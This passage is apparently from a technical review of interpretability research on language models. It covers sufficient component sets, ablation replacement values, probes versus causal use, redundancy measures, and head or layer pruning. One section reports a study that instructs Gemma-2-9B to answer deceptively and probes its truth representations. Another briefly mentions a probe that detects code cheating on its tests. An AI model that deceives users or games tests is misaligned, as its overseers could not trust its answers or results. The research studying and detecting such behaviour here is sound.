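For about a fifth of the predictions he compared, Oskin found two sets of components that had no member in common and could each produce the token without the other. He tested each set by switching off everything else at that position. Losing one set leaves everything else on, so the prediction can change when the network loses either set, even though each is enough in isolation.

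### Searching for a sufficient set

To test a set, Oskin keeps its members, zeroes every other feed-forward unit and attention channel at the position of the prediction, and recomputes the kept components. The set is sufficient if the model still predicts the same token. During this test, a kept unit in layer 8 receives only the embedding at that position and the outputs of kept components in earlier layers. The model computes all other positions as usual, so a kept attention channel can still bring in information from earlier positions.

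Large contributors often fail this test because the components that drive them are gone. The search therefore has to restore their inputs:

1. It starts with the required set, or with the whole carrying set if removing that doesn't change the prediction.
2. While the kept set fails to produce the token, the search looks for the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below its value in the intact model. It adds that member's suppliers, largest first, until the member contributes again. It also treats the prediction itself as a member, with the carrying set as its suppliers.
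3. Once the set works, the search measures the margin that would remain without each member. It drops the largest group of least-needed members that the set can spare, then repeats this step until the set fails without any one of its members.

For example, suppose P adds 3 to the margin, but only when Q is active, and Q adds nothing directly. With P alone, the margin is 0, so the search adds Q. It then keeps both, because the set fails if either is removed.

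Oskin ran the search on 150 predictions by his baseline model. He set aside those that the embedding alone could produce, since they could not be attributed to any component. The search found sufficient sets for 115 predictions, with a median of 8 members. Eight components drawn at random did not reproduce the token for any of the 115, and the eight largest contributors reproduced it for only 7 percent.

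The size of a set does not explain its success. Failed searches had built up sets of 489 components on average without producing the token. A sufficient set also rarely produces its token in other texts. When Oskin kept a set at a position where the intact model would predict something else, the model produced the set's original token in 7 percent of cases, and neither that token nor the intact model's prediction in 89 percent.

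The search checks every candidate set against the known answer, so it shows that a small sufficient set exists but cannot identify one in advance. It may also miss smaller sets. The median sufficient set has between 2 and 16 components in the twelve models from other developers. The following table compares it with the required set in four of those models and the baseline.

| Model | Sufficient set | Required set |
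|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million | 16 | 6 |
| Baseline, 125 million | 8 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2 | 9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 2 | 34 |

The figures are medians over the predictions for which each search succeeded, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same cases. Even so, they show that the size of a sufficient set is a poor predictor of how many components can be removed before the prediction changes. Two components are typically enough to produce the token in both Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but changing the prediction typically takes 9 removals in one model and 34 in the other.

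### Different searches find different sets

Oskin repeated the search on another sample of predictions, starting from random components instead of the required set. The search found a sufficient set for 85 percent of predictions, compared with 89 percent when it started from the required set. The median size was six components in both cases.

He compared the two sets for each prediction using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components the sets share by the number that appear in either. Two sets of six that share three members score 3/9, or 0.33. The sets he found scored 0.31, and random sets of the same sizes scored 0.0004. Roughly half the pairs shared at least half their members, and a fifth shared none. More predictions may have two separate sets, because he compared only two of the sets that might exist for each one.

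Other researchers have found several circuits for the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites examples from small networks trained on toy tasks and from large language models.

Oskin describes such predictions as overdetermined. The word usually means that an outcome has two causes, each sufficient by itself, so it would still happen without one of them. Here, removing one set may change the prediction, because each set was sufficient only when the rest of the network was switched off at that position.

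### Two sets that each work, and an answer that needs both

Suppose components A and B each add 2 to a prediction's margin, and the rest of the network subtracts 3.5. The embedding adds nothing, and no component changes its output when others are ablated.

| Components left on | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 2 | Original token |
| B only | 2 | Original token |
| A, B and the rest (intact) | 0.5 | Original token |
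| B and the rest (A removed) | −1.5 | Rival |
| A and the rest (B removed) | −1.5 | Rival |

A and B are each sufficient to produce the token, but removing either from the intact network changes the answer. Testing A alone switches off both B and the opposing contribution of 3.5, so any positive contribution from A is enough to produce the token. In the intact network, A and B together only just outweigh the opposition, and neither can do so alone.

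Adding more sufficient sets does not necessarily make the prediction more robust. Ten components that each add 2 against an opposing mass of 19.5 also leave a margin of 0.5. Each of the ten would produce the token alone, yet losing any one of them flips the answer. With only A and B but an opposing mass of 1.5, the margin would be 2.5 and the prediction would survive losing either one.

In one of Oskin's traced predictions, where the text ends "then you just", 18 components are enough to produce "have". Removing only the attention channel in layer 1 described earlier changes the intact model's answer, even though more than 46,000 other components are still running. This is a weaker case than A and B because the channel is one of those 18 components.

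In the example, A and B are also separate sets, each of which flips the answer when removed. Each is a separate way to break the prediction, though such sets could easily be mistaken for spare copies. Yavuz looked for them in three models with one to two billion parameters, using two-step questions. One question is who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step is to identify the main character, Simba, and the answer is Scar.

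For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the first-step answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same to twelve random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

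Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the difference is only suggestive. It fits the margin inequality, since more small groups can overturn a small lead. Finding several separate groups that each change an answer may therefore be a sign that the answer is fragile.

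### Putting the other components back

To get from separate sufficient sets to robustness, one needs a further premise: a sufficient set must stay sufficient when other components are put back. If $m(T)$ is the margin when only the components in $T$ are on, the premise for a set $S$ is

$$m(T) > 0 \quad \text{for every } T \supseteq S .$$

In the example, A fails this condition because adding the rest of the network lowers its margin to −1.5. If a set meets the condition, removing anything outside it cannot change the prediction, because what remains includes the whole set. If $k$ sets with no shared members all meet it, changing the prediction takes at least $k$ removals, one from each set.

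Adding components to a kept set does not always help. Oskin also kept the carrying set together with its suppliers, their suppliers and so on, but this preserved only 60 percent of 150 predictions. Including enough suppliers to account for 99 percent of each component's input instead of 90 made the sets larger, yet the share of predictions preserved fell from 59 to 56 percent. Much larger additions did help, as expected given that the full network always gives the original answer.

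In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide a model's weights, rather than its neurons and heads, into small pieces. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each position in a text. They then require every subset that contains the important pieces to give the original output, so that several sets can each produce it.

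A weaker rule would require only that the important pieces work by themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a useless decomposition could satisfy it. This decomposition would have a separate piece for each text in the training data, which would reproduce the model's output on that text and be labeled the only important piece there. It would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from it about how the model works. The stricter rule excludes it because the pieces invented for other texts would interfere when put back.

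The stricter rule also handles pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the margin and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker rule. Removing only the piece that adds 5 may flip the answer, so both are important under the stricter rule. Like the weaker rule, Oskin's sufficiency test can miss such pieces, because it switches off everything outside the kept set together.

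Checking every subset is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample them during training. They scale each unimportant piece by a factor between 0 and 1. Some factors are random, and an optimizer chooses others to change the output as much as possible. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 counted as important at each position.

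| Pieces left on | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 |
| Every piece with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Every piece with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Putting back random amounts of the other pieces improved the average loss from 2.94 to 2.84, but the worst combinations were far more harmful. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. The important pieces were therefore fairly robust to typical additions, but they did not meet the requirement of being robust to every addition.

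Bushnaq and colleagues hope to improve on this, but they argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. An optimizer can combine tiny effects from many unused pieces, which a realistic ablation would almost never do. This is a reasonable defence of a decomposition meant for understanding a model, but it doesn't support a claim that a prediction would survive any loss outside a particular set. Their test also measures changes in the output probabilities, so it doesn't show how many predictions flipped.

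### How the replacement value changes the verdict

In Oskin's removal tests, the results differed by at most seven points whether he used zeros, means or resampled values as replacements. But when he kept a set and replaced everything else, the set preserved the prediction far more often with zeros than with means or resampled values.

The example of A and B suggests one reason. Suppose that, averaged over many texts, A and B each add 0.5 and the rest of the network subtracts 3.

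| Replacement | Margin with A kept and everything else replaced | Margin with A replaced and everything else kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | −1.5 |
| Mean | −0.5 | −1 |

Removing A changes the prediction under both replacements, but whether A is sufficient depends on which replacement is used. The means restore most of the opposition, which makes the test more like the intact network. This could happen in real models, since Oskin found that about three quarters of the opposing mass does not depend on the prompt. But means also restore average support, so they don't always make the test harder.

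*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) had already distinguished two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is damage from the value put in the component's place, which may make later components respond as if to a different input or put them in a state that never occurred in training.

To reduce spoofing, the method replaces the component with one constant for a whole task,

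$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big) \right] ,$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. By definition, no other constant does less average damage. A value drawn at random without regard to the input cannot do less either, since its average damage is an average over constants.

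*Optimal ablation for interpretability* applied optimal ablation to the recipient-naming task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the damage was 11 percent of the damage from zeroing the component, 33 percent of that from replacing it with its mean, and 18 percent of that from resampling it. Most of the importance that these other methods measured for a typical component therefore came from the choice of replacement.

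Yavuz found a case where zeroing and resampling the same neurons lead to opposite conclusions about whether they matter. He asked a small Qwen3 model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected twelve neurons whose zeroing did the most damage. Zeroing all twelve reduced the correct answer's margin by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling the selected neurons' activations from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

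This happens because these neurons barely respond to the question. Their activations typically had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions, so zeroing changes such a neuron about twenty times as much as resampling does. The answer depends on the neurons' steady signal, but that signal appears to contain no information about which capital is correct. Replacing the activations with an optimal constant would probably preserve the signal too, making the neurons look dispensable.

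An experimenter has to remove such steady support to find out whether a prediction needs it, and resampling does not remove it. Here, even zeroing the twelve neurons left nearly three quarters of the margin.

Zeroing and resampling agree when the activations vary more. In Yavuz's two-step questions, zeroing one selected group in the larger Qwen3 model reduced the margin by a median of 1.31 times its original size, and resampling reduced it by 1.37 times. Replacement activations can also add support for a rival answer. When Yavuz copied activations from the first-step question, the logit of rival answers like "Simba" rose by a median of 4.1, while the logit of answers like "Scar" fell by 3.7. About half of the change in the margin came from added support for the rival, which a test of lost support should not count.

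Small sufficient sets also appear when removed components are replaced with something other than zeros. Oskin also fitted a fixed linear map for each layer that predicts the stream after the layer from the stream before it. He used these maps in place of the removed components, which kept the stream closer to its normal state. The maps alone produced the correct token for a quarter of the predictions, because they pass on information from the embedding, and he excluded those cases. For the rest, a search found sets with a median of 18 members, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros.

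This is consistent with the low survival rates under means and resampled values. In those tests, Oskin kept the components he had already chosen and changed what replaced the others. With the maps, he ran the search again and could find sets suited to the new replacements. The similar sizes show that small sufficient sets exist in both settings, but a set that works when the other components are zeroed may still fail when maps replace them.

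## Information that survives a removal may go unused

In most of the counts and search methods so far, a component encodes a token if its output promotes that token. "Encode" can also mean that an observer can decode the token from the component's activity. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the network's activations.

If researchers remove some of a network's components and train a new probe on the rest, the probe learns weights that suit what remains. The network's later layers, however, keep the weights they had before the removal. Their outputs may change, as in self-repair, but they compute those outputs with the same weights.

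Suppose ten units all encode the same yes-or-no fact, as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the network answers "yes" when their sum exceeds 6.5.

| Units zeroed | Sum when the fact is yes | Network's answer | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | No | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | No | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | No | Chance |

After losing four units, the network answers "no" whatever the fact is, although the fact can still be read from any one of the six remaining units. Each unit adds 1 to the margin for "yes" and the threshold subtracts 6.5, so the margin is 3.5 with all ten units and falls to −0.5 with six. The probe's accuracy doesn't depend on that margin and stays perfect until the last unit is gone.

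The replacement value matters here too. If yes and no are equally common, each unit's mean is 0.5. Replacing four units with their means gives a sum of 8 for yes and 2 for no, and the network answers both correctly. It first fails when we replace seven units, which lowers the sum for yes to exactly 6.5. Zeros and means remove the same copies of the fact, so the results differ only because the replacement values change the sum that is compared with the fixed threshold.

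### Degrees of redundancy and vulnerability

Information theory separates these two kinds of damage. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define two quantities for a set of components $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ that carry information about a target $Y$. Both use the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The degree of redundancy is

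$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i; Y)}{I(X;Y)} ,$$

the average number of single components that can each supply a given piece of the information. The degree of vulnerability is

$$\bar v = \frac{\sum_j I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j})}{I(X;Y)} ,$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for every component except $X_j$. It is the average number of components whose individual loss would make a given piece of information unavailable.

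| System | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the fact | 10 | 0 |
| One component has the fact, the others are unrelated | 1 | 1 |
| Three bits, and the fact is whether their sum is odd | 0 | 3 |
| Any two of three components reveal the fact, but none does alone | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that low redundancy does not imply high vulnerability. Both degrees are averages, so they can hide differences within a system. If half the information needs two components together and the other half has two copies, both degrees equal 1, as in the second row.

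Let $v_j$ be component $j$'s term in the sum for $\bar v$, so that the terms add up to $\bar v$. Gutknecht and colleagues prove that ablating component $j$ leaves an uncertainty about $Y$ of

$$H(Y \mid \tilde X^{(j)}) = H(Y \mid X) + v_j \, I(X;Y) ,$$

where $\tilde X^{(j)}$ is the set of components after the ablation and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remained before it. The ablation therefore adds exactly $v_j I(X;Y)$ bits. The result holds for zeros, means and values drawn from an unrelated input, since none of these carries information about the current $Y$. No later processing of these components can recover the lost bits.

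For the ten copies, every $v_j$ is zero. The added uncertainty is still zero if one treats the four removed units as a single component, yet the network fails. The lemma describes the best decoder that anyone could fit after the ablation, whereas a trained network has a decoder fitted to the intact components. Gutknecht and colleagues split the increase in such a network's loss into two parts:

$$\Delta \text{loss}_j = v_j \, I(X;Y) + \left( D_j - D_{\text{intact}} \right) ,$$

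where $D$ measures how far the network's probabilities are from the best ones its components allow. The bound covers only the first part.

Suppose the network in the example gives "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(s-6.5)})$, where $s$ is the sum. When the fact is yes, zeroing four units lowers this probability from 97 to 38 percent and raises the loss by 1.36 bits. When the fact is no, nothing changes, so the average increase is 0.68 bits if the two are equally common. All of this increase comes from the second part. A bound on lost information gives the minimum damage that an ablation can do to a well-fitted network, but it sets no upper limit on how much a fixed network's output can change.

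The information measure can still help predict the effect of removing a neuron. Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and zeroed each neuron in three layers of five. Zeroing neurons with a larger $v_j$ tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across the three layers. The size of a neuron's weights or activations was a much less consistent predictor.

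### Random subsets and erased directions

Some of the best-known evidence for redundancy comes from newly fitted probes. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked a random fifth of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. On a task with ten categories of image, a linear probe trained on those units came within 5 percent of the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole layer. They could discard up to nine tenths of the units on this task and still train a new probe to 90 percent of the full accuracy, but only about a fifth on a task with 102 species of flower.

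*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* cites this work by Nanda and colleagues when it links redundancy to robustness. But the units are interchangeable only for a probe that can learn new weights for each subset. Nanda and colleagues did not test whether ResNet50's original output layer would work with a fifth of its inputs. In the ten-copies example, a random fifth is two units, which is enough for a new probe but too few to reach the threshold of 6.5.

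Some older studies remove decodable information from a model and measure how its behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from the final states of BERT, an early transformer language model. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common answer.

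A probe of BERT could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for guessing. Erasing this information left BERT's word predictions as accurate as before, at 94 percent. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information, such as whether a noun is plural, cut that accuracy to 12 percent. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy in detecting a property was almost unrelated to how much erasing it harmed BERT's predictions.

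The erasure was crude, however. For parts of speech it removed 585 directions, and removing that many random directions was enough to cut accuracy to 56 percent. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three properties and found that random removal did more damage than the targeted erasure for two of them. They also used two methods that were more precise and removed at most 45 directions. Erasing detailed parts of speech with these methods left accuracy at 65 or 71 percent, while random removal had almost no effect. BERT does depend on this information, but much less than the original experiment suggested.

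Removing too little causes a different error. Many experimenters remove only the direction their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with a state that contains the same fact twice, $h = (y, y)$. The probe reads the first copy, and the experimenter deletes it. If the network reads that copy, it fails even though the second is intact. If it reads the second copy instead, its output doesn't change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the fact.

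In one of Jiang's small sequence models, a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing one direction reduced accuracy by about a third, but a newly trained probe could still decode the depth perfectly. In other models, removing one direction had little effect. Erasing all the linearly decodable information reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 percent, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. Therefore, unless the information is actually gone, an unchanged answer isn't evidence that the network doesn't need it.

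The same caution applies to Sharma, Dawes and Raval's (2026) finding in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. A probe could decode nesting depth from their two-layer models, but removing the directions it used had almost no effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. They also found that the removed directions help determine where the second layer attends, so the models may use the depth information more than the first test suggests.

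### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

A probe can also rely on different features than the model does, even when both respond to the same fact. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model with nine billion parameters. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A probe at layer 20 could separate true from false statements almost perfectly.

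Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer's state into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how much small changes in each feature shifted the model's margin between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. The researchers then subtracted groups of 16 features from the stream and let the model continue.

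| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings ("shared") | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. The group in the first row did best because its selection also accounted for how active each feature was. Removing that group flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1 percent. Selecting features by alignment alone ignores activations, a weakness it shares with the logit-lens counts.

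Tiwari and colleagues also removed larger and larger groups of shared features, starting with the most important. The share of flipped answers rose to 31 percent when they removed 96 features, then fell to 10 percent when they removed all 126. The average signed margin, which they label the probe's margin but interpret as the model's confidence in its answer, fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then recovered to 1.87. The margin's average size, ignoring sign, stayed between 1.7 and 2.8, so the recovery did not mean that the model had stopped giving clear answers.

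Tiwari and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lowest-ranked features, which reduce the margin. Removing the first 96 features lowered the average margin by 2.18, and removing the last 30 raised it by 1.77. Both rankings ignore sign, as does Oskin's ranking by absolute contribution, so they mix features that support an answer with features that oppose it. A probe can use either kind to decode the fact, so the number of decodable features removed is a poor predictor of the damage.

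These results come mainly from one model, one layer and one task. A smaller test shows how a readout can also survive a removal. The test used a probe that detects code that cheats on its tests, and the sparse autoencoder's features preserved only 26 percent of the probe's margin. Removing the features closest to the probe flipped about a third of its classifications on the autoencoder's reconstruction, but almost none on the original activations. Although its weights were fixed, the probe could still use the signal that the autoencoder had missed.

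### If the later layers can adapt

Redundancy can make a damaged network easier to repair, because later layers can learn to use the information that remains. In the ten-copies example, lowering the threshold from 6.5 to 5 after the loss of four units corrects every answer, and no unit has to learn the fact again. But an ablation experiment tests the network before any repair, so being easier to repair does not make the network more robust to ablation.

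Retraining the readout can correct a mismatch with the network's altered states, but it cannot restore lost information. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) tested retraining in recurrent networks with an added pathway modelled on the cerebellum. Disabling the pathway greatly reduced accuracy on two memory tasks. Retraining only the output layer then recovered part of the lost accuracy on one task and very little on the other, where accuracy mostly stayed near chance. New linear decoders also performed poorly on the damaged networks' states, which suggests that much of the usable information was gone.

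Later layers can also adapt to the loss of a neuron before it happens. Gutknecht and colleagues trained more digit classifiers with a form of dropout that silenced one random neuron in a chosen layer on every pass. Zeroing a neuron in that layer after training reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 percent in the standard networks. With no neurons zeroed, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate.

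Dropout trains the later layers to work with missing inputs, but it also changes how the neurons share information, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In the first of the three layers, the degree of vulnerability fell about a hundredfold, while the degree of redundancy rose only moderately. Redundancy is the closer of the two measures to a count of the neurons that each encode the digit, so the large gain in robustness did not require a similar increase in that number.

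## When many encoders do protect a prediction

Networks can often lose much more than a single neuron. Researchers have switched off over a tenth of a language model's attention heads, or deleted a whole layer, with little effect on average performance. These results are the best evidence that redundancy protects a network. But they mostly come from removing components that contribute little and averaging over many predictions, so they don't show that a particular prediction would stay the same without the components that contribute most to it.

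### Attention heads that a model can spare

The idea that most heads are dispensable goes back to two papers from 2019. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in a transformer that translates English into French. Only eight of the 96 heads that process the English sentence significantly changed translation quality when removed individually, and in four of those cases the quality improved. Most layers still worked with one of their sixteen heads. The exception was the last of the layers that connect the French output to the English input, where keeping only the best head lowered the translation score by 13.6 points, from 36.

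They then removed heads from all layers together, starting with the least important. They estimated a head's importance as

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| ,$$

where $\xi_h$ multiplies the head's output and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on input $x$. The translation model lost 20 percent of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT lost 40 percent. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply, and Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads have to stay.

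The heads that a model could spare may have contributed little, rather than duplicating other heads. In a smaller translation model, early in training, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass through the data onward, the model could lose up to 40 percent of its heads and keep at least 85 percent of its score. Training had made the heads' contributions less equal, leaving some heads with little effect on the score.

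In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of heads. Their English-to-Russian model lost 38 of the 48 heads that process the English sentence, and its score fell by only 0.15 points. But they gave each head a gate, penalized open gates, and continued to train that half of the network while the gates closed. The remaining heads could therefore learn to do without the others, which they can't do in an ablation. Kadem and Zheng cite both papers for the claim that models can lose a majority of their heads without catastrophic harm, but only the paper that retrained the network supports it.

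Some heads in newer models can also be removed with little loss of accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. On average, they could zero more than 12 percent of the heads and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, within 1 percent of the original. They selected the heads separately for each input, and the best criterion was usually how small a head's output was compared with others in its layer. A head with almost no output contributes very little to any margin, so removing it is harmless whether or not another head does the same job.

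Attention heads overlap in what they compute. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reconstructed the internal vectors of some heads as weighted sums of the vectors of two to five others. For keys, which help determine where a head attends, five other heads explained about 76 percent of the variation on ordinary text. Yet replacing half the stored vectors with reconstructions lowered the scores of two models by 4.5 to 5.5 points on average across five benchmarks, and lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score by more. These reconstructions also relied on linear maps made to recover the missing vectors, which a network does not have after an ablation.

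### Deleting a whole layer

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models and compared their top predictions with those of the intact models. In the June 2025 version, they report that models keep 72 to 95 percent of their top predictions without retraining. Deleting middle layers did the least damage. The range cannot include the first layer, since deleting it was catastrophic in every model.

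Removing an entire layer left at most 95 percent of predictions unchanged, so at least one in twenty changed, and in the worst case more than one in four did. Lad and colleagues suggest that the middle layers are robust because several pathways do overlapping work, or because later layers repair the damage.

Another reason may be that a middle layer contains few of a prediction's largest direct contributors. In the released GPT-2, Oskin found that the last three of the twelve layers hold 67 percent of the carrying set, which had a median of 77 components in that measurement. The other nine layers share about 25 components, an average of fewer than three each, while the median required set in the same model has 12. This comparison is rough because deleting a layer also removes its opposing contributions and changes what later layers receive. Those indirect effects can be large for the first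 layer, since every later layer depends on it.

### Why random removals usually miss

Suppose a network has $n$ components and $s$ of them are strong supporters of a prediction. If an experimenter removes $k$ components at random, the expected number of supporters among them is $ks/n$. With 46,080 components, 50 supporters and 128 removals, this is

$$\frac{128 \times 50}{46{,}080} \approx 0.14 .$$

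About 87 percent of such removals include no supporters, and fewer than 1 percent include two or more. To remove 13 supporters on average, the experimenter would have to remove about 12,000 components, a quarter of the network.

Random removal also takes away roughly the same fraction of the support as of the opposition. On average, the margin falls by $k/n$ times the sum of all contributions to it, which here is less than 0.3 percent of that sum. Individual draws vary little around this average if the contributions are small. With 210 logits of support and 200 of opposition spread evenly over all the components, removing 128 components at random would typically shift the margin by about 0.1.

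Oskin's controls are consistent with this. In his baseline, removing up to 128 random components changed at most 5 percent of predictions, while removing the 128 largest contributors changed nearly all of them. In the twelve models from other developers, random removals changed fewer than 5 percent of predictions until he removed more than a hundred components. When he removed the largest contributors instead, the median prediction changed after 8 to 64 removals, depending on the model.

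He also removed much larger sets, made up of the carrying set, its suppliers, their suppliers and so on. The table compares these with random sets of the same size. The third column is the average number of carrying-set members in a uniformly random set.

| Model | Components removed | Expected carriers in a random set | Predictions changed, random set | Predictions changed, traced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
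| OPT, 125 million | 700 | 0.5 | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 984 | 1.7 | 2% | 97% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 3,224 | 3.4 | 6% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3,726 | 1.9 | 2% | 100% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 11,114 | 6.7 | 7% | 98% |

Mistral can lose 11,000 random components and keep 93 percent of its predictions, but its median required set has only 34 components. The first result is relevant to scattered, accidental damage and the second to a removal that targets the prediction's support, so neither is a better measure of robustness in general.

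Random removal does more harm when the components are large and the experimenter removes many of them. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies a reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads that solves mathematics problems. It reports that removing 128 heads made no significant difference to accuracy, whichever heads they were. Removing 512 random heads reduced accuracy from 64 to 37 percent, and removing 512 that the researchers had singled out as important reduced it to 28 percent. Because 512 is over a quarter of all the heads, even a random selection of that size is likely to include many that matter.

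The order in which heads are removed also affects how suddenly performance fails. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) scored attention heads with SHAP, a method for dividing credit among contributors. Zeroing a few heads with extreme scores improved accuracy, but zeroing more made it collapse. Zeroing random heads, or heads with scores near zero, caused a gradual decline. The paper suggests that the collapse comes when the last of several circuits fails. But a single group of heads that jointly support a prediction could produce the same pattern, because predictions stay correct until the lost support exceeds their margins.

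### Averages that hide changed predictions

Even a targeted removal can look harmless when its effect is averaged over a corpus. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, zeroed a group of nine heads in Pythia 1B on 2,000 examples of natural text.

| Average over 2,000 examples | Intact | Nine heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.955 | 6.005 |
| Logit of the correct token | 12.19 | 9.19 |
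| Correct top predictions | 27.9% | 21.1% |

The loss rose by only 0.05, although the correct token's logit fell by 3.00. Xu attributes the difference to redundant pathways that partly rebuild what the heads had supplied. But the loss on a token is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the correct token's logit, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The competing tokens therefore shared most of the fall, and the drop in the raw logit overstates the damage.

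The model still lost a net 136 correct answers, almost a quarter of those it had. The average loss could stay nearly level because improvements on tokens the model was already getting wrong can offset damage to tokens it was getting right. Accuracy can miss changes too, since replacing one wrong token with another doesn't affect it.

Damage from pruning shows up more clearly on some benchmarks than on others. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that put most of their attention on the marker at the start of a text. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even when no token is useful to it, the head must still attend to something, often the marker. The researchers pruned the heads with the highest attention to the marker and compared this with pruning by two standard criteria. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model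 with four billion parameters, at a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent.

| How they chose what to remove | Average on eight multiple-choice tests | School mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 64.9% | 86.1% |
| Attention to the opening marker | 64.3% | 31.7% |
| Weights and activations | 61.8% | 18.8% |
| Weights alone | 50.2% | 1.7% |

After pruning with the first method, the model solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems as before, even though its multiple-choice average barely changed. The damage also differed greatly between methods at the same pruning ratio.

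The results of the two tests probably differ partly because a multiple-choice question requires the model only to rank a few answers, while a worked solution is a long sequence of predictions. If each token independently had a 99 percent chance of staying the same, a 100-token solution would have only a 37 percent chance of staying unchanged. Real errors are not independent, and a changed word does not always make the answer wrong, but most long texts can still change even when each token is very likely to stay the same. The effect varies between models. With the same method and ratio, the twelve-billion-parameter Gemma-3's score on the mathematics problems fell only from 71.5 to 66.7 percent.

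### When the number of encoders helps

Some predictions survive the loss of all their main contributors. For up to 14 percent of predictions, depending on the model, Oskin's search in the twelve models from other developers found no removal from the top of the ranking that changed the answer.

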